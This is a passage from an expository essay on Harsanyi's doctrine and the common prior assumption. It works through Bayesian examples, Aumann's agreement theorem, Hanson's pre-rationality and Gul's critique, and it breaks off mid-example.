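# Harsanyi's Doctrine and Whether Learning from Shared Sampling Can Justify a Common Prior

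## Priors, evidence and the common prior assumption

Harsanyi's doctrine is the claim that rational people hold different beliefs only because they have different information. It is named after John C. Harsanyi, an economist who shared the 1994 Nobel prize for work on noncooperative game theory, the study of how people choose when each person's best choice depends on what the others do. If the doctrine is right, any set of rational beliefs, however far apart, could be reproduced by giving everyone the same initial probabilities and having each person update them on what he or she has seen.

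Economists rely on a close relative of the doctrine, the common prior assumption, in most models where some people know things that others do not. They have defended it on two grounds. One is the doctrine itself, a thesis about what rationality demands. The other is that people who have watched the same process for long enough will have learned the same probabilities, whatever they thought at the outset. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, report that economists most often appeal to shared experience to justify assuming that people's priors differ little. Whether that appeal works depends largely on what "prior" means.

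### Bayes' rule in a small case

Vera and Tom inspect a crate of light bulbs that is either sound or bad. Whether it is sound or bad is the *state*, a full description of whatever the people in a model are uncertain about. In a sound crate, one bulb in ten is a dud; in a bad crate, four in ten are. Both inspectors assign probability 0.2 to the crate being bad. Each then picks a bulb at random, tests it in private and puts it back. The test result is a *signal*, a piece of evidence that may bear on the state. The probability of a signal given a state is a *likelihood* (for example, 0.4 for a dud if the crate is bad). Likelihoods determine how a person interprets a signal. Someone who thought duds were equally common in both kinds of crate would learn nothing about the state from finding one.

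A *prior* is a person's probabilities over states and signals together, before any signal comes in. So it contains more than the figure 0.2, although people often use the word for that figure alone. The likelihoods are part of it too. Vera and Tom have the same prior, and a single table can therefore hold it:

| Vera's bulb, Tom's bulb | Crate bad | Crate sound |
|---|---|---|
| dud, dud | 0.032 | 0.008 |
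| dud, works | 0.048 | 0.072 |
| works, dud | 0.048 | 0.072 |
| works, works | 0.072 | 0.648 |

For example, the entry for a bad crate, a dud for Vera and a working bulb for Tom is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048.

Now let that be what happens: Vera's bulb is a dud and Tom's works. Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, the probability of a state after the signal. Multiply the probability of the state by the likelihood of the signal in that state, and divide by the total probability of the signal. For Vera,

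P(bad | dud) = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.16 = 0.5.

For Tom the same calculation with a working bulb gives 0.12 / 0.84, or one seventh. They now disagree sharply about one crate, and neither has made a mistake. If they show each other their bulbs, both will go to the second row of the table and arrive at 0.048 / 0.120 = 0.4. Their whole disagreement came from their information, and it vanishes when they pool it. Harsanyi's doctrine amounts to the claim that all rational disagreement is of this kind. (It would not have vanished if Vera and Tom had shared the 0.2 but held different likelihoods.)

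### The assumption as Aumann states it

The game theorist Robert Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives the general version of this set-up, starting from a finite set of "states of the world". Each state of the world specifies the state of the crate and everything else any player might be uncertain about, including the signals and, in a game, the action each player takes. The bulb example has eight states of the world, one for each number in the table.

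Each player i has a prior p^i, which is a probability measure on this set, and an *information partition*, which divides the set into cells that do not overlap. A player can tell which cell contains the true state of the world, but cannot tell apart the states inside that cell. Vera's partition has two cells, one with the four states in which her bulb is a dud and one with the four in which it works. Tom's divides the same eight states according to his own bulb. A player's posterior is the prior conditioned, by Bayes' rule, on the cell that contains the true state.

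The common prior assumption is that there is a probability measure p such that p^1 = p^2 = … = p^n = p. It does not require equal posteriors, as the example of Vera and Tom shows. Aumann calls it the only element of his model that is not a tautological consequence of the Bayesian approach. Authors can easily make the assumption without noticing, by writing "let p be the probability of" with no superscript indicating whose probability it is. Aumann finds the assumption throughout the literature on auctions, bargaining, insurance, signalling and many other topics.

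An event is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A test based on the players' partitions starts with the true state of the world and adds every state that some player cannot tell apart from it. It then adds every state that some player cannot tell apart from those, and continues until there are no more to add. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains the whole of the resulting set. In the bulb example, the set grows to include all eight states. Vera, holding a dud, cannot rule out that Tom has a dud as well; if he had one, he could not rule out that hers works; and so on round the table. Vera knows that her bulb is a dud, but neither that nor anything else about the crate is common knowledge.

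Aumann argues that the priors themselves must be common knowledge. If Tom were unsure what Vera's prior was, the descriptions of the states of the world would be incomplete, and the modeller ought to split each state into several, one for every prior Vera might have. Others have been less willing to accept this. Harvey Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four assumptions that Aumann's best-known theorem needs but its statement leaves out. The first is that people commonly know, of some particular prior, that it is the one they share. This leaves a gap for anyone who wants to derive the common prior assumption from Harsanyi's doctrine, because even if the same evidence warrants the same belief, it does not follow that people know which belief that is, let alone commonly know it.

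Aumann mentions that people sometimes call the common prior assumption itself "the Harsanyi Doctrine", but it is better to keep the two apart. The assumption is a condition on a model, true or false of a given list of priors, and a modeller can impose it for convenience. One pragmatic reason Aumann gives is that with one prior, every difference in probabilities is a difference in information, so an economist can study the effects of information alone. The doctrine is a claim about rational people. In Aumann's wording, those who have "always been fed precisely the same information" have no rational basis for different probabilities. A modeller may use the assumption and think the doctrine false, but the doctrine, if true, is meant to explain why the assumption is more than a convenience. Hanson (2006) notes that some theorists take common priors to follow from common knowledge of rationality,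 while others do not find the argument compelling.

### Harsanyi's lottery

A technical obstacle led Harsanyi to common priors. Gul (1997) recounts in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists* that until Harsanyi's work spread, economists had models with no uncertainty and models with objective probabilities that everyone shared. They rarely managed to study situations in which one person knew something others did not.

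Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, illustrates the difficulty, a regress of expectations, with two sellers who compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first seller's price will depend on what he expects the second's costs to be, what he thinks the second expects the first's costs to be, what he thinks the second thinks he expects, and so on. In Bayesian terms, this is an infinite sequence of probability distributions over probability distributions, which later writers call a belief hierarchy. Harsanyi conceded that the mathematics was manageable but thought it hopelessly cumbersome.

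Harsanyi proposed to model two sellers' incomplete information about each other as a lottery. Before either seller acts, chance makes four draws. Two determine each seller's costs and financial resources, and the other two determine how much each seller finds out about his rival. Each seller sees only the two draws that concern himself. Harsanyi calls everything private to a player the player's *type*. Both sellers know the joint probability distribution from which chance draws the types, which he calls the basic probability distribution, R*. The sellers are then like card players who know the pack and the rules but not how the cards fell. In Harsanyi's terms, this turns a game with incomplete information, in which the players do not know what game they are in, into a game with complete but imperfect information, in which they know the game but have not seen every move. Game theory already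 had methods for games of the second kind.

The substitution is legitimate only under a condition. Write c_i for player i's type and c^i for the types of all the others. In the original game, player i has subjective probabilities R_i(c^i | c_i) about the others, given his own type. In the lottery game he gets his probabilities by conditioning the known distribution, R*(c^i | c_i). Harsanyi calls the two games Bayes-equivalent when they have the same strategies, types and payoffs and when

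R_i(c^i | c_i) = R*(c^i | c_i) for every player i.

Harsanyi then postulates that equivalent games should be played the same way, reasoning that a Bayesian uses a subjective probability exactly as he would use a known objective probability of the same value. The condition that everyone's beliefs come from one distribution by conditioning is the common prior assumption in a different notation.

Two players' beliefs can each be coherent even though no common prior R* could have produced both. Suppose each of two sellers has low or high costs. Whatever his own costs, the first seller thinks it 90% likely that his rival's are the same, while the second thinks the first equally likely to have low or high costs. Let r(LH) be the probability under R* that the first seller has low costs and the second high, and likewise for the other combinations. The first seller's beliefs require r(LL) = 9 r(LH)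 and r(HH) = 9 r(HL), and the second's require r(LL) = r(HL) and r(LH) = r(HH). Then r(LL) = 9 r(LH) = 9 r(HH) = 81 r(HL) = 81 r(LL), so r(LL) is zero. The other three probabilities must then also be zero, so the four cannot sum to one.

Harsanyi calls beliefs *consistent* when a basic distribution exists and *inconsistent* when none does. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968), he shows that the basic distribution in a consistent game is essentially unique, and he argues that one should use a consistent model unless there are special reasons not to. He also extends the theory to inconsistent games for the cases that need it. Some theorists still study games without common priors. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, prove that such games have equilibria under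 broad conditions.

Harsanyi acknowledged that the lottery is unrealistic if taken literally, because it implies that each player exists for some time, however short, before learning his own type. He offered a second reading, in which the lottery schematically represents the social process that brought these particular people together, as seen by an outside observer with exactly the information common to all the players. The mathematics of the lottery does not settle whether the players themselves were ever in that observer's position.

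### What a common prior rules out

People with a common prior can still disagree a great deal, as Vera and Tom do at 0.5 and one seventh. But Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal.

For the proof, let A be the event, q1 and q2 the two posteriors, and M the set that the test for common knowledge gives when it starts from the true state of the world.

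1. The posteriors are common knowledge, so the first person's posterior is q1 at every state of the world in M, and the second person's is q2 at every one.
2. M consists of whole cells of the first person's partition. In each such cell C the posterior is q1, which means that p(A and C) = q1 × p(C).
3. Add these equations up over all the cells in M. The result is p(A and M) = q1 × p(M).
4. M consists of whole cells of the second person's partition too, so by the same steps p(A and M) = q2 × p(M).
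5. Since p(M) is positive, q1 = q2.

The last step uses the common prior. With two priors, step 3 would be about p^1 and step 4 about p^2, and nothing would follow from combining them.

Vera and Tom do not violate the theorem, because their posteriors are not common knowledge. Suppose they write down their posteriors and reveal them at the same moment. Vera could have reached 0.5 only by drawing a dud, and Tom could have reached one seventh only by drawing a working bulb, so each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 0.4. Making posteriors public can change them even when they are already equal. If both had drawn duds, both would have written 0.5, and on seeing the other's number both would have moved to 0.8 (0.032 / 0.040, from the first row).

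The agreement that the theorem guarantees does not imply that people have pooled their information. If two fair coins are tossed and Vera sees only one while Tom sees only the other, each will assign probability one half to the coins matching, whatever he or she saw. These posteriors are common knowledge and equal, as the theorem requires, yet Vera and Tom could determine whether the coins match by combining what they saw.

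In the 1976 paper, Aumann describes Harsanyi's view that differences in subjective probability should come only from differences in information. He remarks that the theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still openly disagree. He does not consider the evidence conclusive, because such people may suspect one another of errors in arriving at their posteriors, by which he means systematic biases rather than slips of arithmetic. His caution seems right. An open and lasting disagreement shows that at least one premise of the theorem is false, but a shared prior is only one of the premises. The others include correct updating and, if Lederman is right, common knowledge that everyone updates correctly. The disagreement would be clear evidence against a common prior only if one could be sure that all the other premises held, which is hardly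 ever possible with real people.

### Two things called a prior

Vera and Tom held the figure of 0.2 before they tested a bulb, but they had surely seen other evidence by then. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior after one signal serves as the prior for the next. A prior in a model is therefore the belief that people hold at the point where the modeller happens to start, and it usually comes from a long history that the model leaves out.

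A *primitive prior* is the belief that a person is supposed to hold before any experience. A *stage-game prior* is the belief about chance moves with which a player enters one round of a game, possibly after much earlier experience. The second term comes from Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, who study people playing the same game repeatedly while chance draws the types afresh each time from a fixed distribution that the players do not know. They point out that a Bayesian in this position also has a prior about the entire learning process, which need not be the same as the stage-game prior. They call the latter a "prior" only because everyone else does, and admit that the term is inaccurate once the game is part of a longer history.

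Suppose Vera and Tom disagreed before they had seen any crates. Vera began as if she had already seen two crates, one of them bad, and so gave probability 0.5 to the first crate's being bad. Tom began as if he had seen ten, one of them bad, and gave it 0.1. They then inspect a thousand crates together, find out afterwards which ones were bad, and count 200. Vera's probability that the next crate is bad is (1 + 200) / (2 + 1000), about 0.201. Tom's is (1 + 200) / (10 + 1000), about 0.199. A model of the next inspection that gives both of them a prior of 0.2 will describe them very well, even though their primitive priors still differ as much as they did at the start.

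Harsanyi's doctrine concerns primitive priors. Before the first crate, neither Vera nor Tom had any information, so by the doctrine they should have had the same probability. Since they didn't, the doctrine implies that at least one of them fell short of full rationality. The argument from experience concerns stage-game priors, and it can succeed even if people's primitive priors differ and they were perhaps entitled to differ. Conversely, the doctrine could be true while stage-game priors differ. If Vera had spent her career with one supplier and Tom with another, a model that starts at today's crate and leaves out those careers would have to give them different priors, even if their primitive priors were identical.

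A thousand shared crates may therefore be an excellent reason to assume a common prior for the next one, without being a reason to believe that rationality determines people's initial beliefs. They are also little help in a situation with no earlier rounds, such as a war or a new technology, where a modeller needs some other ground for assuming a common prior. Even for the next crate, the two inspectors need to have learned more than the share of bad crates. The prior also includes the dud rates of 0.1 and 0.4, which they cannot learn from a record of which crates were bad unless they also counted the dud bulbs in each.

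## The argument for tracing beliefs to one prior

If Harsanyi's doctrine is right, Vera's initial 0.5 for a bad crate and Tom's 0.1 cannot both have been fully rational. The usual argument for the doctrine takes away, a piece at a time, whatever each person has learned:

1. A rational person updates by Bayes' rule, so present beliefs are earlier beliefs conditioned on what the person has learned since.
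2. If two rational people now have different beliefs, look for something that influenced one and not the other, such as a friend or a career. Treat it as information, and go back to the time before it arrived.
3. If their beliefs differed even then, look for an earlier influence and go back again.
4. Eventually no influences remain. Neither person has any information that the other lacks, so neither has a reason for any belief that the other does not have too.
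5. Their beliefs at that point are therefore the same. This is their common primitive prior, and whatever separates them later is information.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a short version of the argument in *The Complexity of Agreement*. Whatever someone names as the first cause of a difference in priors, such as their kindergarten teachers, one can go back to the time before it took effect. This eventually leads back to DNA at conception, and Aaronson wonders how much confidence people should place in an opinion if they know that different genes would have given them the opposite one.

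Two parts of the argument are open to doubt. Step 2 treats every influence as information. A teacher may give a pupil facts, but also a habit of trusting some kinds of evidence more than others, and a blow to the head can change a person's beliefs without telling him anything. Bayes' rule covers only the changes that come from learning that something is so. The argument also moves from having the same reasons to having the same beliefs, which works only if reasons settle exactly what to believe. If they leave some latitude, two people with identical reasons might start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 for the same claim, just as two people choosing between identical bulbs might pick different ones.

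### Tastes and probabilities

The statistician Leonard Savage derived both a person's utilities and their probabilities from that person's preferences. Aumann asks why economists accepted that utilities are personal but mostly did not accept this about probabilities.

Harsanyi argues that utilities express tastes, which it would be silly to call unbiased or objective, but that probabilities can sensibly be described this way. We criticise people for wishful thinking, which means letting what they want affect what they expect. We also ask experts how likely something is, but nobody can sensibly ask an expert what to like. He therefore holds that only a difference in information can justify a difference in probabilities.

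These observations show that a person's probabilities can be judged by some outside standard, but not that only one number meets it. Someone can think 0.99 is a foolish probability for a bad crate, given no evidence, without thinking that only one value is sensible. Deference to experts doesn't settle the question either, because experts usually have more evidence than the people who consult them, and deferring to someone with more evidence is reasonable whether or not priors are common. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) quotes Savage's remark that his theory does not deny that two reasonable people may have different degrees of confidence on the same evidence. It also reports the economist Stephen Morris's objection that it makes little sense to allow for individual beliefs and then require them to be equal.

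Aumann knew that Savage's views did not fit his argument easily, and he sought Savage's support in a long footnote. Savage tried as far as possible to rid his probabilities of personal elements, and liked to point out that all "reasonable" priors lead to similar conclusions after enough observations. But this supports shared experience as the source of agreement. If rationality had already made the priors identical, observations would not be needed to bring their conclusions together.

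The footnote also suggests adding the common prior assumption to Savage's system through an axiom that, when rationality is common knowledge, risk-averse people with precisely the same information never bet against each other (hedging aside). Suppose that Vera and Tom, before their first crate, agree that Tom will pay Vera 70 cents if it is bad and Vera will pay Tom 30 cents if it is sound. Vera expects to gain 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 30 = 20 cents. Tom expects to gain 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 70 = 20 cents. Both want to bet, and each knows that the other has no private information. The axiom forbids this bet. But someone who thinks that rational people can start from different priors would see it as an ordinary bet between people of different opinions, and the axiom gives that person no further reason to change their mind. Aumann thinks it "just possible" that Savage would have welcomed the assumption.

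### The empty shells

Genes are a difficulty for the argument because people differ from birth in ways that may affect what they believe. Aumann answered this in a 1985 working paper but left the answer out of the published version in 1987. In *Why the Empty Shells Were Not Fired* (1992), the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa reconstructs the answer and explains why Aumann omitted it.

The idea is to treat genes as information too. The argument starts with a hypothetical intelligence that can do logic and mathematics but does not yet know which person it will become. At birth, conception, or earlier, this "empty shell" learns its genes, updates its prior, and becomes a person with tastes and opinions. Before then, on this account, nothing distinguishes one shell from another, so all shells have the same prior.

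Gilboa has two preliminary doubts. The first is that the conclusion needs a principle of insufficient reason, which treats things as alike unless there is a reason for them to differ. One could as well assume that people differ and ask what made them alike. Scientists often find agreement more puzzling than difference, and they study learning partly to explain it. The second doubt is about what a shell's prior could be. In Savage's approach, a person's probabilities are derived from preferences, and a purely logical being may have none. One can suppose that a shell cares about what will happen to the person it becomes, but its preferences are then purely hypothetical, since it exists only before there is anything to choose.

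Aumann himself found the more serious flaw. Suppose two shells, a and b, are each a list of the propositions they believe, and the lists are identical. If both include "I am smarter", then a is certain that a is smarter than b, and b is certain that b is smarter than a. The shells are the same from the inside but disagree about the world. A perfect reasoner might not be so conceited, but both lists could instead include "I am more likely than the other shell to become player 1", which violates no law of logic. Excluding such beliefs requires assuming that the shells agree about the world as well as having the same list, which takes a second appeal to insufficient reason.

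Removing the word "I" and giving the shells only impersonal sentences, such as "a is smarter than b", does not make their lists identical. Each shell also needs to know which one it is, because otherwise, once it has become a person, it won't know whose utility to maximise. One list would therefore include "I am a" and the other "I am b".

Gilboa considers whether there could be still emptier shells, which find out later whether they are a or b. He imagines an angel who whispers "You are David" into one shell's ear. The message helps only a shell that knows the ear is its own, and such a shell already had some notion of itself. If the angel instead speaks on the radio to two identical shells in one room, they receive the same broadcast, process it in the same way, and remain identical. Even "The shell by the window is David" does not help a shell that doesn't know it is by the window. Gilboa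 concludes that rational beings cannot learn their own identity, and so can never have been in completely identical positions. He adds that this also weakens arguments in moral philosophy that start from people who do not know who they are, including Harsanyi's own and John Rawls's "original position".

The flaw matters less for beliefs about crates than for beliefs about people. If two identical lists both give probability 0.3 to a bad crate, the shells agree about the crate, since "the crate is bad" has no "I" in it. But the common prior in Aumann's model covers everything the players are uncertain about, including one another's actions, where the first person matters. Even for crates, the argument needs the principle of insufficient reason to make the lists identical.

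### Where priors come from

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson also considers a time before people had their priors, but he does not assume that the people were all alike then. He asks what one person can consistently believe about how their own prior came about.

In an ordinary model the priors are common knowledge, so nobody can give any probability to having had a different one. Hanson therefore builds a larger model in which a state is a pair: an ordinary state, together with a list p_1, …, p_N of the priors that the N people receive. Each person i has a *pre-prior* q_i over these pairs. Pre-priors may differ from person to person. Hanson's one requirement, which he calls *pre-rationality*, is that for every ordinary event E

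q_i(E | p_1, …, p_N) = p_i(E).

A person's prior should equal the pre-prior updated on who received which prior. So once person i knows their own prior p_i, i learns nothing more about E from the other people's priors.

The crates show how much this demands. Suppose that Vera's 0.5 and Tom's 0.1 come from a gene for pessimism about crates, and that nature was equally likely to deal the two dispositions the other way round. Pre-rationality requires Vera's pre-prior to give a bad crate probability 0.5 if she received the pessimistic disposition and Tom the optimistic one, and 0.1 if they received them the other way round. By Bayes' rule, she must then think that if the crate is bad, the probability that she was the one to receive the pessimism is

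(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.25 / 0.30,

or about 0.83. If the crate is sound, it is 0.25 / 0.70, or about 0.36. So Vera has to believe that the dealing of the genes was related to the condition of a crate that she had not yet seen, and related in such a way as to make her right. For Tom the same calculation gives about 0.17 and 0.64. He has to believe that the genes favoured him. Neither belief is compatible with ordinary genetics. If Vera and Tom both accept that the swap would have made no difference to the crate, pre-rationality requires p(bad) to be the same for both of them.

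Hanson's own example is a pair of astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. By the same reasoning, each must think that the process that produced their own prior was sensitive to the size of the universe in a way that the other's was not. Hanson's later blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* gives a simpler case. If you learned that someone had put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and changed your prior at random, you would probably want to reverse the change. Hanson concedes in the post that many people are not persuaded by the bare claim that beliefs should differ only with information, which is why he looked for an argument.

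This argument avoids the problem with the shells, because people in Hanson's larger model know from the outset who they are and are uncertain only about which prior they will have. Its conclusion is also weaker than Harsanyi's doctrine. It permits different priors among people who disagree about where the priors came from, and such disagreement may sometimes be justified. For example, someone who thinks a neighbour's upbringing systematically taught the neighbour errors can consistently keep a different prior. The argument also does not specify which prior people should share if they agree about origins.

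*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an online essay, discusses an objection by Wei Dai, who had written two posts about Hanson's paper. Suppose a programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. To be pre-rational, the robot would have to think that the programmer's coin was correlated with all the later ones, but the robot knows there is no such correlation. Dai concluded that pre-rationality presupposes a rational creator. Hanson replied that it only requires taking into account what one knows about how one was made. The essay agrees with Hanson on this point. There does seem to be something wrong with a robot that knows its opinion about coins came from an irrelevant coin flip and keeps the opinion anyway, even though it violates no law of probability.

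The pre-rationality condition doesn't tell the robot which prior to adopt instead, and the robot has no pre-prior from which to derive one. The essay doubts whether a condition on pre-priors can have any force for an agent that has none. Hanson answered that one should collect constraints on rationality one at a time, without expecting any of them to provide a complete method for becoming rational. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the condition doesn't specify a better prior. The requirement that probabilities add up to one doesn't tell an incoherent person which of them to change, and nobody rejects it for that reason. Hanson's answer is weaker against the complaint that the robot has no pre-prior.

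Dai also thinks that if accidents of birth undermine an optimistic prior, they should undermine inherited tastes too, so rational people would end up sharing utilities as well. Hanson disagrees, arguing that probabilities and utilities mean different things. Hanson's argument therefore depends on much the same contrast between tastes and probabilities that Aumann drew. The contrast is easier to defend here because Hanson uses it only to say that a belief, unlike a taste, can be a worse guide to the world because it came from an irrelevant source.

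### One body of evidence, one rational belief

Philosophers debate a thesis very close to the doctrine without tracing beliefs back to any origin. The *uniqueness thesis* is that a given body of evidence permits only one fully rational attitude to any proposition. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* defines a permissive case as a proposition and a body of evidence for which more than one attitude is rationally permitted, and permissivism, the opposing view, as the view that there is at least one such case. Someone who thinks that Vera and Tom may reasonably start at 0.5 and 0.1 is a permissivist.

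*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* states the thesis in Bayesian form, as the claim that there is some prior μ such that anyone whose total evidence is E is fully rational about a proposition P only if their confidence in P equals μ(P | E). This version removes the imaginary history from Harsanyi's doctrine. It concerns the relation between evidence and belief, so it doesn't matter whether there was ever a time when people had no evidence, or whether the idea of people as empty shells makes sense. This seems the best way to state the doctrine, but it also shows that the step from the same reasons to the same beliefs is an assumption. The thought experiment of going back to a time before anyone had evidence illustrates the thesis but doesn't prove it.

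Permissivists can point to disagreement among careful people. Scientists argue in print for decades, and jurors debate a verdict at length and know where everyone stands, yet they may still disagree without being obviously irrational. Given Aumann's agreement theorem, this seems to refute the Bayesian thesis. Permissivism is attractive partly because it lets both sides be blameless, but *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* argues that it fails to do so in many philosophical disputes.

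Lederman replies with examples in which people share a prior but do not commonly know it. The first involves a number from 1 to 6 and two people, Evens and Odds. Evens always has a uniform prior and learns only whether the number is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}. Odds learns only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. If it is in {1, 2, 3}, his prior is uniform, like hers. If it is in {4, 5, 6}, his prior gives 4/9 to the number 5 and 1/9 to each of the other five numbers.

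Evens always gives a probability of 1/2 that the number is even, because each of her pairs contains one even number. Odds answers 1/3 if the number is in {1, 2, 3}. If it is in {4, 5, 6}, he answers (1/9 + 1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9), which is also 1/3. Since neither answer depends on the number, both answers are common knowledge. If the number is 1, both have the uniform prior and update correctly, yet they disagree openly and permanently. This is possible because they lack common knowledge that they share a prior. For all Odds knows, the number might be 3, in which case Evens could not rule out 4, and so could not rule out the lopsided prior.

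In a second example, the two people have common knowledge that they share a prior, but not of which prior it is, and their probabilities stay at 2/3 and 1/2. A defender of uniqueness might object that this could not happen to ideally rational people, because they could work out the one rational prior by reflection. Lederman thinks the defender can resist this objection. Perhaps the rational prior depends on physical facts about chances, which reflection cannot reveal. Or perhaps reflection can reveal it, but it is hard to find, as the truth about a difficult mathematical conjecture may be. Both replies are reasonable, but they leave a gap between the doctrine and the common prior assumption.

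Another difficulty is identifying the one rational prior. Harsanyi (1983), in *Bayesian decision theory, subjective and objective probabilities, and acceptance of empirical hypotheses*, wanted rational criteria for choosing priors. He discussed a preference for simpler hypotheses, the maximum-entropy principle (roughly, choosing the most spread-out probabilities that fit what one knows) and the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. For the first crate, indifference gives a probability of 0.5 that it is bad if the alternatives are "sound" and "bad", but two thirds if they are "sound", "slightly bad" and "very bad". Rational people would therefore need to agree on how to divide up the possibilities before the principle could give them a common prior.

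Cyril Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, argues that Harsanyi's approach fails for social events even if it works for lotteries. Suppose there are good criteria for choosing priors, and Ann uses them. Her expectations about Bob should depend on what he will do, which depends on his own prior. If she doubts that Bob uses the same criteria, following them may give her the wrong expectations about him. So the criteria are right for Ann only if she believes that others accept them, and that belief is itself another subjective probability. Hédoin prefers to ground common priors in belonging to a community with a shared history, so his justification no longer rests on rationality alone.

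Hédoin is equally critical of a formal defence that Aumann published in 1998, in reply to Faruk Gul's objection that the stage before anyone had information may never have existed. Aumann considers a family of possible distributions of information among the players, and includes with each one the cases in which some of them know less. He assumes that players with the same information have the same probabilities, and that players who learn something update by Bayes' rule. Together these assumptions imply a common prior. In the initial stage, which can be entirely hypothetical, nobody knows anything, so the first assumption makes the players' probabilities equal. If one player then receives information, followed by the other, each ends up with the same initial probabilities conditioned on his or her own information.

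Hédoin calls this defence "merely formal and even tautological", because the first assumption already contains the conclusion. He also cites sports betting to dispute Aumann's remark that there is no evidence of people who knowingly hold different priors. The betting is weak evidence, since gamblers may have different information or enjoy gambling, but his main objection is right. The proof uses the assumption about equal information only in the imagined case where the players know nothing, and someone who accepts different priors would reject the assumption in that case.

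## Whether there is an earlier stage at which beliefs agreed

Aumann's 1998 proof, Harsanyi's lottery, and the argument that traces beliefs back past teachers and genes all start from a stage at which nobody knows anything. Economists call this, whether real or imagined, the *ex ante stage*. For two inspectors with a crate in front of them, it is the moment before either reaches in. Two governments that distrust each other may never have been in such a position. If so, a common prior is a belief that neither government ever held, and it is hard to know what someone who assumes one is claiming.

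### Gul's dilemma

Gul raised this problem against the main theorem of Aumann's 1987 paper. Aumann proved that if the players share a prior, and each maximizes their expected payoff given their information at every state of the world, then the prior distribution of their joint actions is a *correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution over joint actions under which no player who knows only their own action would expect to gain by changing it.

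Hédoin illustrates this with a game in which Ann and Bob can each be mild or aggressive. If both are mild, each gets 4, and if both are aggressive, each gets nothing. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Their common prior gives probability one third to each outcome except the one in which both are aggressive. If Ann is mild, she thinks Bob is equally likely to be mild or aggressive, so either action has an expected payoff of 2.5 for her. If she is aggressive, she is sure that Bob is mild, so she gets 5 and would get only 4 by being mild. The same holds for Bob, so the prior is a correlated equilibrium.

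Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, asks what the prior in such a model represents. On a historical reading, there was an ex ante stage, "a situation which actually occurred at some previous time". Ann and Bob held the prior then and have learned something since. On what Gul calls the hierarchy reading, there are only Ann's and Bob's present belief hierarchies, and the states are a way of writing them down. To record that Ann isn't sure what Bob thinks, the modeller needs a separate state for each opinion she believes he might have. One state is actual, and the others exist only to describe what Ann and Bob believe.

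Neither reading lets Aumann derive equilibrium from Bayesian rationality, as he wanted to. If states only encode hierarchies, then, as Gul writes in the abstract of *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, the prior stage is meaningless, and neither Aumann's key assumption nor his conclusion can be interpreted. If the stage was real, the assumption makes sense, but Bayesian rationality does not require it. Savage's axioms apply to one person at a time, so they do not make Ann's probabilities equal to Bob's or make either player's probabilities known to the other. It is also unclear how Ann could have held this prior, since it gives probability two thirds to her being mild, a strange belief about a choice that is still hers to make.

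In his published reply, Aumann argued that it did not matter whether the earlier stage was real, because any axiomatic system depends "crucially on hypothetical, artificial situations that never existed". He took the common prior assumption to express Harsanyi's idea of how beliefs should be related to information, an idea that does not require such a stage to have occurred.

It also follows from Aumann's position that no history could be evidence against the assumption. Suppose there was an early stage at which Vera and Tom commonly knew that their priors differed. Aumann would infer that they already had different information, and that one can imagine a still earlier stage at which they agreed. Hédoin thinks the most charitable reading of this reply is as a statement of method, that economists have committed themselves to explaining behaviour by information. This is a respectable commitment,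 but it gives Vera and Tom no reason to have the same beliefs.

Aumann is right that theories of rational choice are full of hypothetical situations, and Savage's own theory needs preferences between acts that nobody will ever have the chance to choose. But Vera's present beliefs and tastes settle which of two imaginary bets she would prefer, and they do not settle what she would believe if she had no information. Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, show this with five states and two players. One player learns whether the true state is among the first three or the last two, and the other learns whether it is among the first two or the last three. If both start with probability 1/5 for every state, each will then consider the remaining states equally likely. But the first player would have the same posteriors after starting with 1/6 for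 each of the first three states and 1/4 for each of the last two. People act on their posteriors, so nothing the players did later would reveal whether they had started with the same prior.

Hellman and Pintér conclude that "posteriors are prior to priors". If people have only present beliefs, we can ask whether those beliefs *could* have come from a common prior.

### Agreement without a past

Harsanyi's consistency condition requires that people's beliefs could have come from a common prior. Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, recalls that in the early 1990s he called this property "consistent priors" because it is weaker than having equal priors and leaves open what people believed about their own types. Most theorists now call it the common prior assumption, which obscures the difference between consistent and equal priors.

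The condition is mathematically well defined on the hierarchy reading, but Gul objected that we do not know what we would be accepting if we accepted it. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, try to answer him by finding a property of people's present beliefs that is equivalent to consistency. When everyone's beliefs are common knowledge, consistency just means that the beliefs are the same. When they are not, Bonanno and Nehring propose that it means agreement on every aspect of belief that is common knowledge.

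Aumann's theorem covers only one such aspect, the probability of an event. An example of Gul's shows why this is too little. In terms of the crates, suppose Vera has opened a crate and knows whether it is bad. Tom has not looked, and his probability that it is bad is either 0.4 or 0.5. Whatever she found in the crate, Vera thinks the two figures equally likely. All of this is common knowledge. There are four states, and a ticket pays the following number of cents in each:

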